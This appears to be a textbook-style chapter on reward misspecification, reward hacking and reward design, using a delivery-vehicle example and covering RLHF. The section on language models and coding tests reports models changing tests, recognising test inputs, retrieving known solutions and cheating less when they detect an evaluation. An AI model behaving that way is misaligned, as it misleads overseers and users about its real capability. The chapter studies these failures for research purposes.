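It is better to judge an error by how much more it raises one policy's score than another's. With the penalty of 100, the fast route scores 0.01 × 900 = 9 points too high and the cautious route 0.001 × 900 = 0.9 points too high. Regret cannot exceed the difference, 8.1 points, and is in fact just below it. An error that raised every policy's score by the same amount would cause no regret.

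This also explains why penalties of 101 and 103 lead to such different results. If the true penalty were 103 and the designer wrote 101, the vehicle would take the wrong route, but the regret would be less than 0.01 points. The actual gap is 8 points because both numbers are about 900 below the true penalty.

### Why more optimisation makes it worse

If the reward is correct, a more capable agent does at least as well as a less capable one, because it picks the best policy from a larger set. If the reward is faulty, the score it gives each policy is the policy's true utility plus an error. An agent that searches for the highest score will find both good policies and policies whose scores the error inflates. The more policies it can search, the larger the errors it can find.

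Suppose the delivery vehicle learns to drive in stages, and the penalty stays at 100 throughout. In the last stage it finds a third route, which takes 12 minutes and ends in a crash on 1.5% of trips.

| What the vehicle has learned | Policy it chooses | Written score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Stay parked | 0 | 0 |
| The cautious route | Cautious route | 6.89 | 5.99 |
| The fast route as well | Fast route | 6.91 | −2.09 |
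| The 12-minute route as well | 12-minute route | 7.16 | −6.34 |

The written score rises at every stage, but the true utility rises at first and then falls sharply. A designer who checked the vehicle's behaviour after the second stage would have concluded that the reward worked.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) looked for this pattern in an early systematic experiment, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine misspecified rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars in traffic, setting social distancing rules during the COVID pandemic, playing the Atari game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. For each, they defined a true reward that they withheld from the agents during training. They then trained neural networks of different sizes. The largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

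They sorted the errors into three types. In a *misweighting*, the reward includes the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. In an *ontological* error, it uses a different measure for the same idea, such as high average speed when the goal is short journey times. In an error of *scope*, it covers only part of the area or period that matters.

| Task | Error in the written reward | Type | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
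|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too low | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too low | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed instead of journey time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Health cost too low | Misweighting | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
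| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes, but not suddenly |

The clearest case is the traffic task in which the reward measures average speed instead of average journey time. The agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. This let the many cars on the highway move faster, which raised average speed, but it also raised average journey time because the car on the ramp was stuck.

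In most of the tasks, the written and true rewards were positively correlated even when the agent was exploiting the difference between them. So a designer who finds that the two are correlated in a sample of behaviour can't conclude that the written reward is safe to maximise.

Two of the five failures depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, but Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital visits. Many patients would prefer that policy. In the COVID task, larger networks kept hospital use and restrictions low by acting early, but failed only on political cost. The traffic results are stronger evidence, because nobody wants a car to wait on a ramp forever.

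The four harmless cases were harmless only in the sense that larger networks did not lower the true reward. In Riverraid, an agent rewarded for surviving without shooting also scored more points in the actual game, because a plane that survives longer passes more checkpoints. But with the reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training eventually lowered the true reward.

### Whether a wrong reward can be safe to maximise

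Some wrong rewards do no harm, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when a simplified reward will never mislead. The paper calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A pair that is tied under one function but not the other doesn't count.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1 point. A reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which together have twice the true value.

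Their main theorem rules out such simplifications when the agent can choose its policy freely. It assumes that:

- there are finitely many states and actions
- the reward depends only on the current step
- the set of policies contains an *open set*, which roughly means that it includes a policy whose action probabilities can all vary slightly in any direction

Under these conditions, if two reward functions are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same value, they rank all the policies in the same order. The set of all policies that may choose actions at random meets the third condition. So does the set of all such policies that score within some margin of the best, so considering only good policies doesn't avoid this result.

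A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, just as the delivery utility is a weighted sum of deliveries, collisions and minutes. Each reward function therefore has a direction in which its score rises fastest. If these directions differ for two reward functions, an agent that can change its policy slightly in any direction can raise one score while lowering the other.

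For example, suppose the designer writes a collision penalty of 800, which ranks the three original policies correctly. A policy that randomly takes the fast route on 80% of trips and the cautious route on the rest scores 1.17 under the written reward, higher than staying parked, but its true utility is −0.47.

For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward, some other reward function ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected a gap in this theorem, which also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. For the three delivery policies, a penalty of exactly 791 gives such a reward function. The fast route then scores zero, tied with staying parked, and the cautious route stays on top.

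Skalse and colleagues' conclusion that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so unsafe to optimise seems too strong as practical advice. Their theorem shows only that a misranked pair of policies exists, not that training will lead to the worse one, and they concede that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". For example, a vehicle that maximises a reward with a penalty of 800 still takes the cautious route.

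Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a less strict definition, described in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). It uses a reference policy, such as what human drivers do now, and a written reward that correlates with the true one. The written reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy does. If the human drivers take the cautious route, a reward with a penalty of 100 is hackable, but one with a penalty of 800 is not. This definition is closer to what a designer needs to know, though checking it requires measuring the true utility of the trained policy.

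### The boat that never finished the race

The best-known real case comes from CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats around a course. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress towards the finish. OpenAI used it to test learning algorithms and assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average about 20% more than human players.

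This reward has no term for finishing the race, which is the whole purpose of the task. Most human players would finish anyway, so for their runs the score measures racing reasonably well. The score is misleading only for a strategy that people have little reason to try. The same post notes that imperfect measures often work well, and the boat harmed nobody.

### Language models and coding tests

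When a program passes its tests without doing the job, the reward is wrong by a full point, the largest error a pass-or-fail check allows. A language model can get that point by writing code that recognises the test inputs, changing the tests, or finding a copy of the solution. On a hard task, where honest attempts rarely pass, any of these may be by far the easiest way to get the reward.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models violate their instructions to pass tests. In its tasks, the tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of tasks based on real software projects. Models cheated less on a second set based on shorter programming problems.

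Models also cheat on tasks that they could solve honestly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports a study by the code editor company Cursor, in which an AI model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. The reviewer judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports that nearly every model tested searched for the answer, mostly on the hardest problems.

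The evaluation organisation METR ran into this problem when it tried to measure the capability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model once extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures reliable. Even so, counting every pass as a success would have overstated the model's ability many times over.

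These figures come from tests, not from training, but developers train coding models on the same kind of check. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model learned that its grader rewarded something other than what its users or developers wanted. The model increasingly followed the grader as training went on, as one would expect if training rewards whatever passes.

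More capable models don't always cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that cheating generally increased with capability, but that newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks at least some of the time, with no clear trend by capability. AISI suspects that the details of how developers train a model matter a great deal. A more capable model can find more ways to cheat, but its developer may also have done more to discourage cheating.

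Telling a model not to cheat has had mixed results. In a 2025 METR experiment that Rogero reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 70% with an instruction not to reward hack, and 95% with an instruction to use methods the task's designer had probably intended. A newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, responded better. It gamed 37.5% of impossible coding problems without an instruction and 20% with one, according to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's report on the model.

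Frequent cheating is not inevitable in a capable model. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports December results from the safety firm Gray Swan, which ran models through 25 scenarios, not all of them about coding. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

But a low cheating rate on a test may not carry over to ordinary use. In a small experiment from November 2026, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. In one environment, though, Fable cheated in 34% of runs, and this fell to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, some of the improvement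 on such tests comes from models recognising that they are being tested.

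## Testing a written reward before relying on it

A designer can find some of these errors with simple arithmetic, often before training an agent. Knox and colleagues developed eight such checks and applied them to rewards from 19 research papers on autonomous driving. They studied the rewards from ten of these papers in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers.

### Eight checks

A reward that fails any of these four checks has a flaw:

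- *Unsafe shaping.* The designer looks for terms that score how the agent behaves instead of what it achieves, and asks whether a theorem or a good argument shows that they are harmless. At least 13 of the 19 papers had shaping terms, for example for staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes.
- *Wrong order.* The designer takes two trajectories that everyone would rank the same way and checks whether their returns agree.
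- *Wrong tolerance for risk.* The designer calculates the crash rate at which driving and not driving score the same, and compares it with the rate people would accept.
- *Learnable loopholes.* If a trained agent keeps doing something undesirable, the designer calculates the return of one such trajectory, then edits out the bad behaviour, changing as little else as possible, and calculates the return again. If the return falls, the reward encourages the behaviour.

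The other four checks give warnings that the designer should follow up:

- *Missing outcomes.* The reward ignores something that people care about, such as the passengers' comfort.
- *Redundant outcomes.* Two terms measure the same thing. A collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs, for instance, both count damage to the vehicle.
- *Trial-and-error design.* The designer kept adjusting the reward until the trained agent behaved well. All eight teams that described their process had done this, like most of the practitioners whom Booth and colleagues surveyed.
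- *Incomplete description.* The designer hasn't written down the full reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run. Only one of the ten papers gave all of these.

Like Booth and colleagues, Knox and colleagues do not object to tuning a separate shaping reward by trial and error. They also accept changing the true reward if watching the agent has changed the designer's view of what the task is about.

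### Comparing two trips whose order nobody disputes

To check whether a reward ranks outcomes in the right order, Knox and colleagues compare a vehicle that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Presumably nobody would choose the certain crash. Nine of the ten rewards allow this comparison, and seven of those nine give the crash a higher score.

One of the seven comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. As Knox and colleagues describe it, the reward gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 points for each kilometre per hour of speed gained. It deducts 2 points for leaving the lane completely and 0.00002 points for wrecking the vehicle. On a route of one kilometre at 60 kilometres per hour, the returns are:

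- stay parked: 0
- crash halfway: 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501
- arrive safely: 1000 + 3 = 1003

The penalty for the damage equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. The crash scores worse than a safe arrival almost entirely because it ends the trip before the vehicle can earn the other 500 points.

An agent trained on this reward won't necessarily crash, because arriving safely scores twice as much. But if it drives badly, the reward gives it no reason to stay parked. The calculation leaves out discounting and relies on assumed speeds and route lengths, but the gap is 501 points, so other reasonable assumptions would hardly change the order.

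The same kind of comparison works for policies. Suppose one taxi service always drops its passengers off halfway, while another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest in advance. A reward equal to the share of the route covered gives both services an average of 0.5. Knox and colleagues would rather use the service that cancels, so this obvious measure of progress needs revision.

### How many crashes a reward accepts

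A reward can score a parked car above a crash and still favor driving even when crashes are far too frequent. The delivery vehicle's reward with the dropped zero ranks the outcomes correctly, with −101 for a crash on the fast route, 0 for staying parked and 8 for a completed trip. The designer can see the error only by working out how often the vehicle may crash before parking scores higher on average.

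Let S be the return of a successful trip, C the return of a trip that ends in a crash, and P the return of staying parked. If a fraction q of trips ends in a crash, driving and parking score the same when

(1 − q)S + qC = P

Solving for q gives the indifference point:

q = (S − P) / (S − C)

For the fast route, S is 8 and P is 0. The two collision penalties then give:

- penalty of 1000: q = 8 / (8 + 1001) = 8/1009, or one crash in about 126 trips
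- penalty of 100: q = 8 / (8 + 101) = 8/109, or one crash in about 14 trips

The fast route crashes once in 100 trips, so it scores below staying parked with the correct penalty but above it when the zero is dropped. A designer who would never accept a crash every 14 trips can see the mistake without knowing the right penalty.

Only two of the nine driving rewards score the parked car above the crash, so an indifference point can be calculated only for those two. One of them is for a vehicle crossing an intersection. It gives 1 point for getting across, and deducts 0.01 points for every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision. A successful crossing takes four seconds and scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit scores −1. The indifference point, the collision probability at which driving and waiting have the same average score, is (0.8 + 1) /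 (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.165. Driving therefore scores higher on average than waiting even if almost one crossing in six ends in a collision. As the crossing is only about 20 metres long, that is one collision every 0.11 kilometres.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American 16- and 17-year-olds drive per police-reported collision, then divided that distance by 37 to estimate the figure for drunk drivers of the same age. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than this. The strictest allows about one collision per kilometre, 2,000 times the estimated rate for drunk teenagers. One of the nine was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say shouldn't be judged by the standards of real roads.

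The delivery example also does poorly on this scale. If both routes are 10 kilometres long, one crash in 126 trips on the fast route means a collision about every 1,250 kilometres, compared with about every 2,000 for the drunk teenager. The penalty would have to be about 60,000 points to require a sober teenager's record. The vehicle would then stay parked, because even the cautious route leads to a crash about every 10,000 kilometres. The example sets the value of a collision at −1000, but a real designer who saw these figures should ask whether people meant that value.

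A practical objection to harsh penalties is that an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move, and then it can't improve. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin training with a low collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. Because the low penalty is temporary, the final objective keeps the right tolerance for risk.

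Finding the right tolerance is a separate problem. One approach Knox and colleagues suggest is to express every outcome in money, which removes the need for separate weights. Government agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per life.

### Scoring many comparisons at once

One comparison can expose a flaw, but a designer choosing between several rewards needs to know which is closest to what people want. The measure of partial agreement introduced earlier, which Muslimani and colleagues call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, serves this purpose. Its full formula, a version of Kendall's tau, also handles ties:

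(A − D) / √((A + D + X)(A + D + Y))

Here A is the number of pairs on which the person's ranking and the reward's ranking agree, and D is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's.

For the delivery vehicle, people rank the cautious route first, staying parked second and the fast route last. The table shows how four collision penalties score on the three pairs these options form.

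| Penalty | Ranking under the written reward | Coefficient | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | cautious, parked, fast | 1 | 0 |
| 791 | cautious, then parked and fast tied | 0.82 | 0 |
| 103 | cautious, fast, parked | 0.33 | 0 |
| 100 | fast, cautious, parked | −0.33 | 8.08 |

At 791, two pairs agree and one is tied under the reward, so the coefficient is 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82.

The coefficient reflects how many pairs the reward misorders, but not how serious those errors are. A penalty of 103 scores only 0.33 although it leads to the best policy. Muslimani and colleagues consider this sensitivity to misordered pairs an advantage, because an agent that learns while in use passes through many policies before it reaches the best one, and the reward should rank those correctly too. If a designer cares only about the final policy, a low score is a reason to examine the misordered pairs but does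 not prove that the reward will do harm.

In tasks with discounting and no fixed end, potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if both trajectories in each pair start from the same state. If the starting states differ, shaping can reverse the ranking of a pair, and the designer may mistake the shaping, a harmless training aid, for an error.

To test whether the coefficient helps people, Muslimani and colleagues gave 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty task and an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, and asked them which reward would train the better agent. The practitioners chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% with the coefficient, and 95% with the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the workload 3.19, 1.96 and 1.83, respectively. They also took less time on average, but this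 difference wasn't statistically significant, and the comparison leaves out the time an expert needs to rank the trajectories.

This was an easy test for the coefficient. The "expert" ranking came from the task's true measure of success, so it contained no mistakes, and participants could do well by picking the reward with the higher coefficient.

In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave eleven practitioners the harder task of choosing all eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. Participants saw 15 pairs of video clips that a human expert had compared. One group saw the return that their weights gave each clip, and the other group also saw the coefficient.

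Agents trained on the second group's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the first group's, and the second group reported a 30% lower workload. But the groups were tiny. The first had five members, and its average and standard error match what one complete success and four complete failures would give. Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights about 44 times. An algorithm that fitted the weights directly to the expert's 148 comparisons did about as well as these participants, with agents landing on the pad 70% of the time.

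### How many comparisons are enough

In Hungry Thirsty, scores based on a few trajectories agreed closely with scores based on many. Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 reward functions on small sets of trajectories and on a set of 1,200. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.83 for sets of 12 trajectories, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100.

Results from a more complex task, a racing game, are less encouraging. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write ten rewards per round and used the coefficient to pick the five most promising for training. The comparisons came from another AI model that judged the trained agents. The researchers later found that the coefficient predicted which agent this judge would favour clearly better than guessing only with about 100 comparisons or more. Their runs had collected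 at most 40, so they concluded that the filter had probably helped little.

A coefficient computed from 12 trajectories can be close to the one from 1,200 and still poorly predict how the trained agent will behave.

### The comparisons nobody made

A reward can score perfectly on one set of comparisons and poorly on another. The delivery reward with the dropped zero scores 1 on single trips, because the lower penalty doesn't change their order, but it scores −0.33 on the three policies.

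Missing terms are just as easy to overlook. The reward that ignores the pedestrian square gets a perfect score unless the test trips include one across the square.

Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set of trajectories, which they obtain by partly training agents on different rewards. These trajectories include behaviour that no designer would have invented, but they still over-represent what weak agents do. The boat that circled in a lagoon found its strategy by optimising the score, and a sample of ordinary races might never have included it.

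### Treating the written reward as evidence

If no test can cover every situation, the agent could be built to treat its reward as uncertain in situations the designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer called Alice who wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably along dirt paths and not across grass. She tests her reward on terrain with dirt and grass, and it works. Later the robot comes across lava. Alice's reward doesn't properly account for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight in. But the test terrain had no lava, so a reward with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there. Alice's choice of reward therefore gives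 no information about how bad lava is, and a robot that takes this into account can avoid the lava.

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour *in the environment they had in mind*. If the true reward is w, the chance that the designer writes w′ is

P(w′ | w) = e^(βV(w′, w)) / Z(w)

V(w′, w) is the true value, under w, of the behaviour that w′ produces in the training environment. The number β expresses how skilled the designer is, and at β = 0 the designer picks a reward at random. Z(w) is the sum of e^(βV) over all the rewards the designer could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule then turns this around:

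P(w | w′) ∝ P(w′ | w) × P(w)

where P(w) is how plausible w was before anyone saw the written reward.

The delivery vehicle shows what the update does. Suppose the true collision penalty is either 100 or 1000, both equally likely at first, and the designer could write 100, 1000 or 10,000. The designer writes 100, and β is 1. The result depends on whether the fast route was open in the training environment:

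| True penalty | Chance of writing 100, fast route closed | Chance of writing 100, fast route open |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1000 | 0.50 | 0.0003 |

With the fast route closed, penalties of 100 and 1000 both lead to the cautious route, so the written number is almost no evidence of which is true. The vehicle still treats them as about equally likely. When the fast route opens, its average value over the two possibilities is (6.91 − 2.09)/2 = 2.41, compared with 6.44 for the cautious route. The vehicle therefore stays on the cautious route, and the dropped zero does no harm.

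If the fast route is open during training, the vehicle takes it under a penalty of 100. If the true penalty were 1000, this behaviour would be worth −2.09, and a competent designer would almost never choose a reward that leads to it. The vehicle therefore becomes more than 99.9% certain that the true penalty is 100. Inverse reward design protects against situations the designer didn't consider, but it makes the agent more confident in a mistake the designer could have seen and didn't correct.

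Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the update with cautious planning. The robot draws a sample of plausible rewards and chooses the behaviour that does best under the worst of them. This requires a reference point, because adding a constant to the features can change the worst case. For example, if the starting position counts as zero, a very uncertain robot will stay where it is.

The tests used small simulated grid worlds. The training maps had dirt and grass, and about 5% of each test map was lava. The robot reliably avoided lava when its sensors identified the terrain directly. It also handled a case in which two sensors agreed during training but one later misidentified lava as the target. Results were worse when the reward relied on a classifier that had been trained without examples of lava and had to label it as something else.

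The method needs a known training environment, a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one, and a planner that can work out what each candidate reward would lead to. This planning takes a lot of computation, since Z(w) covers every reward the designer might have written. Cautious planning also has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid valuable things, such as a pot of gold, as well as dangerous ones, such as lava.

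### Writing one reward for each environment

No human designers took part in those tests. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) tried the same update with real people and a different aim, to make rewards easier to write. Participants set the weights separately for each environment instead of looking for one set that works everywhere. The algorithm treats each set as independent evidence and multiplies the probabilities.

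Thirty people wrote a separate reward for each environment in grid worlds, and 60 did so for a simulated robot arm that had to keep a suitable distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Writing separate rewards took 51% less time on average than writing one reward for all environments, and the resulting behaviour had 70% less regret in new environments. Regret remained lower when the researchers also applied the Bayesian update to the single rewards, so the update alone does not explain the advantage.

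The participants were online workers who moved sliders until the behaviour matched a trajectory on the screen. A real designer usually has no such trajectory to copy. The approach helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. When every environment contained all five kinds of terrain, it did about as well as writing a single reward, presumably because writing a reward for one environment was then as hard as writing one for all of them.

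### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

A finished reward mainly shows which behaviour the designer considers *best* in the training environment. It gives little information about how the designer would rank the alternatives, which may matter in other environments. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an assistant that buys plane tickets. Alice wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the right flight, a nonstop one for $7. She has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, but she can't tell this from the result. The next time, the assistant books a cheaper overnight flight.

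Active inverse reward design asks Alice to choose between reward functions, including ones that lead to flights she wouldn't want. One question offers two reward functions that ignore stopovers. The first would select an overnight flight for $6, the second a daytime flight for $8. She picks the second, and the algorithm infers that she dislikes flying overnight. After each answer, it updates its beliefs with the rule from inverse reward design, then uses a selection rule to choose the next question.

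A series of small questions can reveal more than one big one. If Alice picks the best of five rewards, there are only five possible answers. If she compares them two at a time, her answers can eventually rank all five, and there are 120 possible rankings. Alternatively, the algorithm can fix most of the weights and let her set one or a few with sliders while she watches how the behaviour changes.

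In simulations, as few as five answers to randomly chosen small questions led to better decisions in new environments than the original method did, and well-chosen questions did better still. The simulations used two domains, one with 100 flights described by 20 features and one with a 10 × 10 grid containing 20 objects. A computer model of a designer gave all the answers, so the results don't show whether real designers can answer such questions accurately.

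The method needs a pool of candidate rewards, the behaviour each one produces, and a designer who can judge that behaviour. It works for overnight flights because the training environment includes some. It can't learn a weight for lava if the training environment has none, because the weight doesn't affect the designer's answers about behaviour in that environment. Mindermann and colleagues suggest choosing the training environments actively as well, but a designer can only add lava after thinking of it.

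## Learning the reward from answers, and what this leaves to the questioner

Inverse reward design starts from a reward function someone has already written. For a task like scrambling an egg, where even a rough formula is hard to write, the designer can fit a reward model to people's answers instead. What the model learns then depends on the questions they are asked.

### The loop

The usual procedure repeats five steps:

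1. The current policy produces trajectories.
2. An algorithm picks pairs of trajectories, or of short segments from them.
3. An annotator says which option in each pair is better.
4. A learning algorithm adjusts the reward model to predict the answers collected so far.
5. The agent trains on the rewards that the model predicts, which changes its policy.

Christiano and colleagues ran these steps in parallel. The reward model makes the loop practical, because an agent may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. In their experiments, annotators judged less than 1% of the agent's experience, and the reward model scored the rest.

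### One fitting step

In step 4, the reward model gives each option a total reward, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference into a predicted chance for each answer. The loss for one answer is

loss = −ln p

where p is the chance that the model gave to the answer the annotator chose. This is the cross-entropy loss, and the learning algorithm minimises its sum over all answers. A prediction of 0.9 for the chosen answer costs 0.11, a prediction of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a prediction of 0.01 costs 4.6, so confident mistakes are the most expensive. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half an answer each way and dropped pairs that the annotator couldn't compare.

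If the reward is a sum of weights times features, Liu and colleagues point out, this is ordinary logistic regression on the *differences* between the two options' features. One step of gradient descent, which moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, is

w ← w + η(1 − p)Δx

Here Δx is the list of features of the chosen option minus those of the other option, and η is the learning rate.

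Suppose the delivery vehicle's reward model starts with all three weights at zero. An annotator compares a completed fast trip with a completed cautious trip and chooses the fast one. Both trips deliver the parcel, neither includes a collision, and the fast one takes 10 minutes less, so Δx = (0, 0, −10). With zero weights the model predicts 50–50. If η is 0.01, the weight on minutes becomes

0 + 0.01 × 0.5 × (−10) = −0.05

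The model now gives the fast trip a 62% chance, and the loss for this answer falls from 0.69 to 0.47.

Other answers will favour the cautious trip and push the weight back up. For a difference of 1 point, Bradley–Terry predicts that 73% of answers will favour the fast trip. If they do, the pushes balance when the model also predicts 73%, which happens at the true weight of −0.1.

The weights on deliveries and collisions are still zero because the two trips don't differ in either respect. No number of further answers about this pair would change these weights.

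### The experiments of 2017

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each came with a written reward, which they hid from the agents and used to measure the results. They also removed indirect clues to the reward. For example, they blacked out the on-screen score and let a run continue after a robot fell over, because ending it early would have revealed that falling is bad.

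Contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips per task, spending three to five seconds on each pair. The researchers compared the results with two alternatives, one in which a program answered the queries according to the true reward and one in which an agent trained directly on the true reward.

On the robot tasks, training with 700 answers came close to training on the true reward. Depending on the task, an answer from a person was between half as useful and just as useful as one from the program. With 1,400 answers from the program, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suspect that the learned reward was also higher for behaviour that usually comes before success, and so worked like a shaping reward.

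The Atari results were more mixed. With the program's answers, agents matched or nearly matched ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong. On Breakout and Space Invaders they improved a lot but never reached that level. People gave 5,500 answers per game, and these were usually about as useful as the program's or slightly less. On Qbert, the agent trained on people's answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on people's answers beat the one trained on the true score, because people gave credit for getting closer to passing a car, not only for passing it. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, so the differences between tasks could partly be luck.

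The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

They then trained agents on behaviour for which no reward existed. The backflip took 900 queries. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 queries, and an Enduro agent learned to drive alongside other cars from about 1,300.

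The timing of the questions mattered. When the researchers asked all of them at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent exploited the gaps. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies.

The contractors' instructions already stated an objective. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was for the robot's centre to move to the right, with height as the tie-breaker, which is a reward function written in English. For the four-legged Ant, the first priority was standing upright, and people's answers then led to better results than the program's. So most of these experiments show that people can pass on a stated objective through a modest number of comparisons. The backflip is better evidence that the method can capture something nobody has put into a formula, but there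 the researchers answered the queries themselves.

### How developers use it for language models

Liu and colleagues describe the standard procedure for language models as a sequence of stages. Developers first train the model to imitate good responses written by people. They then collect comparisons between responses to the same prompt and fit a reward model, often by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

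average reward − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence measures how far the model's response probabilities have moved from those it had before this stage, and τ sets how heavily that change is penalised. Because the reward model is imperfect, the language model could drift without this penalty towards unusual responses that the reward model overrates. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, but they depend on the same answers.

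In one comparison that Liu and colleagues reproduce, the prompt is "Who is the president of South Africa?" One response is only "Jacob Zuma". The other correctly names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking the latest sources. The annotator preferred the second, but it is also longer, more cautious and more polite, so we can't tell from this choice which differences mattered. The fitting step changes the weight of every feature on which the two responses differ, so the reward model may learn to reward length and caution along with accuracy. To separate these features, someone has to ask an annotator to compare a short correct response with a long wrong one.

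### What an answer can teach

To see how much a query can reveal about a weight, imagine changing that weight slightly. If the predicted answers hardly change, the real answers say little about the weight. If they change a lot, the real answers are informative. Fisher information is the standard measure of this. For one Bradley–Terry comparison between options with feature difference Δx, it is

I = p(1 − p) ΔxΔxᵀ

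The first part, p(1 − p), measures how uncertain the answer is. It is 0.25 when answers split evenly, 0.09 when they split 90–10, and close to zero when everyone agrees. The second part, ΔxΔxᵀ, is an outer product, a table whose entry for any two features is the product of the options' differences in those features. If the options don't differ in a feature, its row and column are zero. The total information is the sum of the information from separate answers. If only one weight is unknown, its standard error after n answers is roughly 1 divided by the square root of that total.

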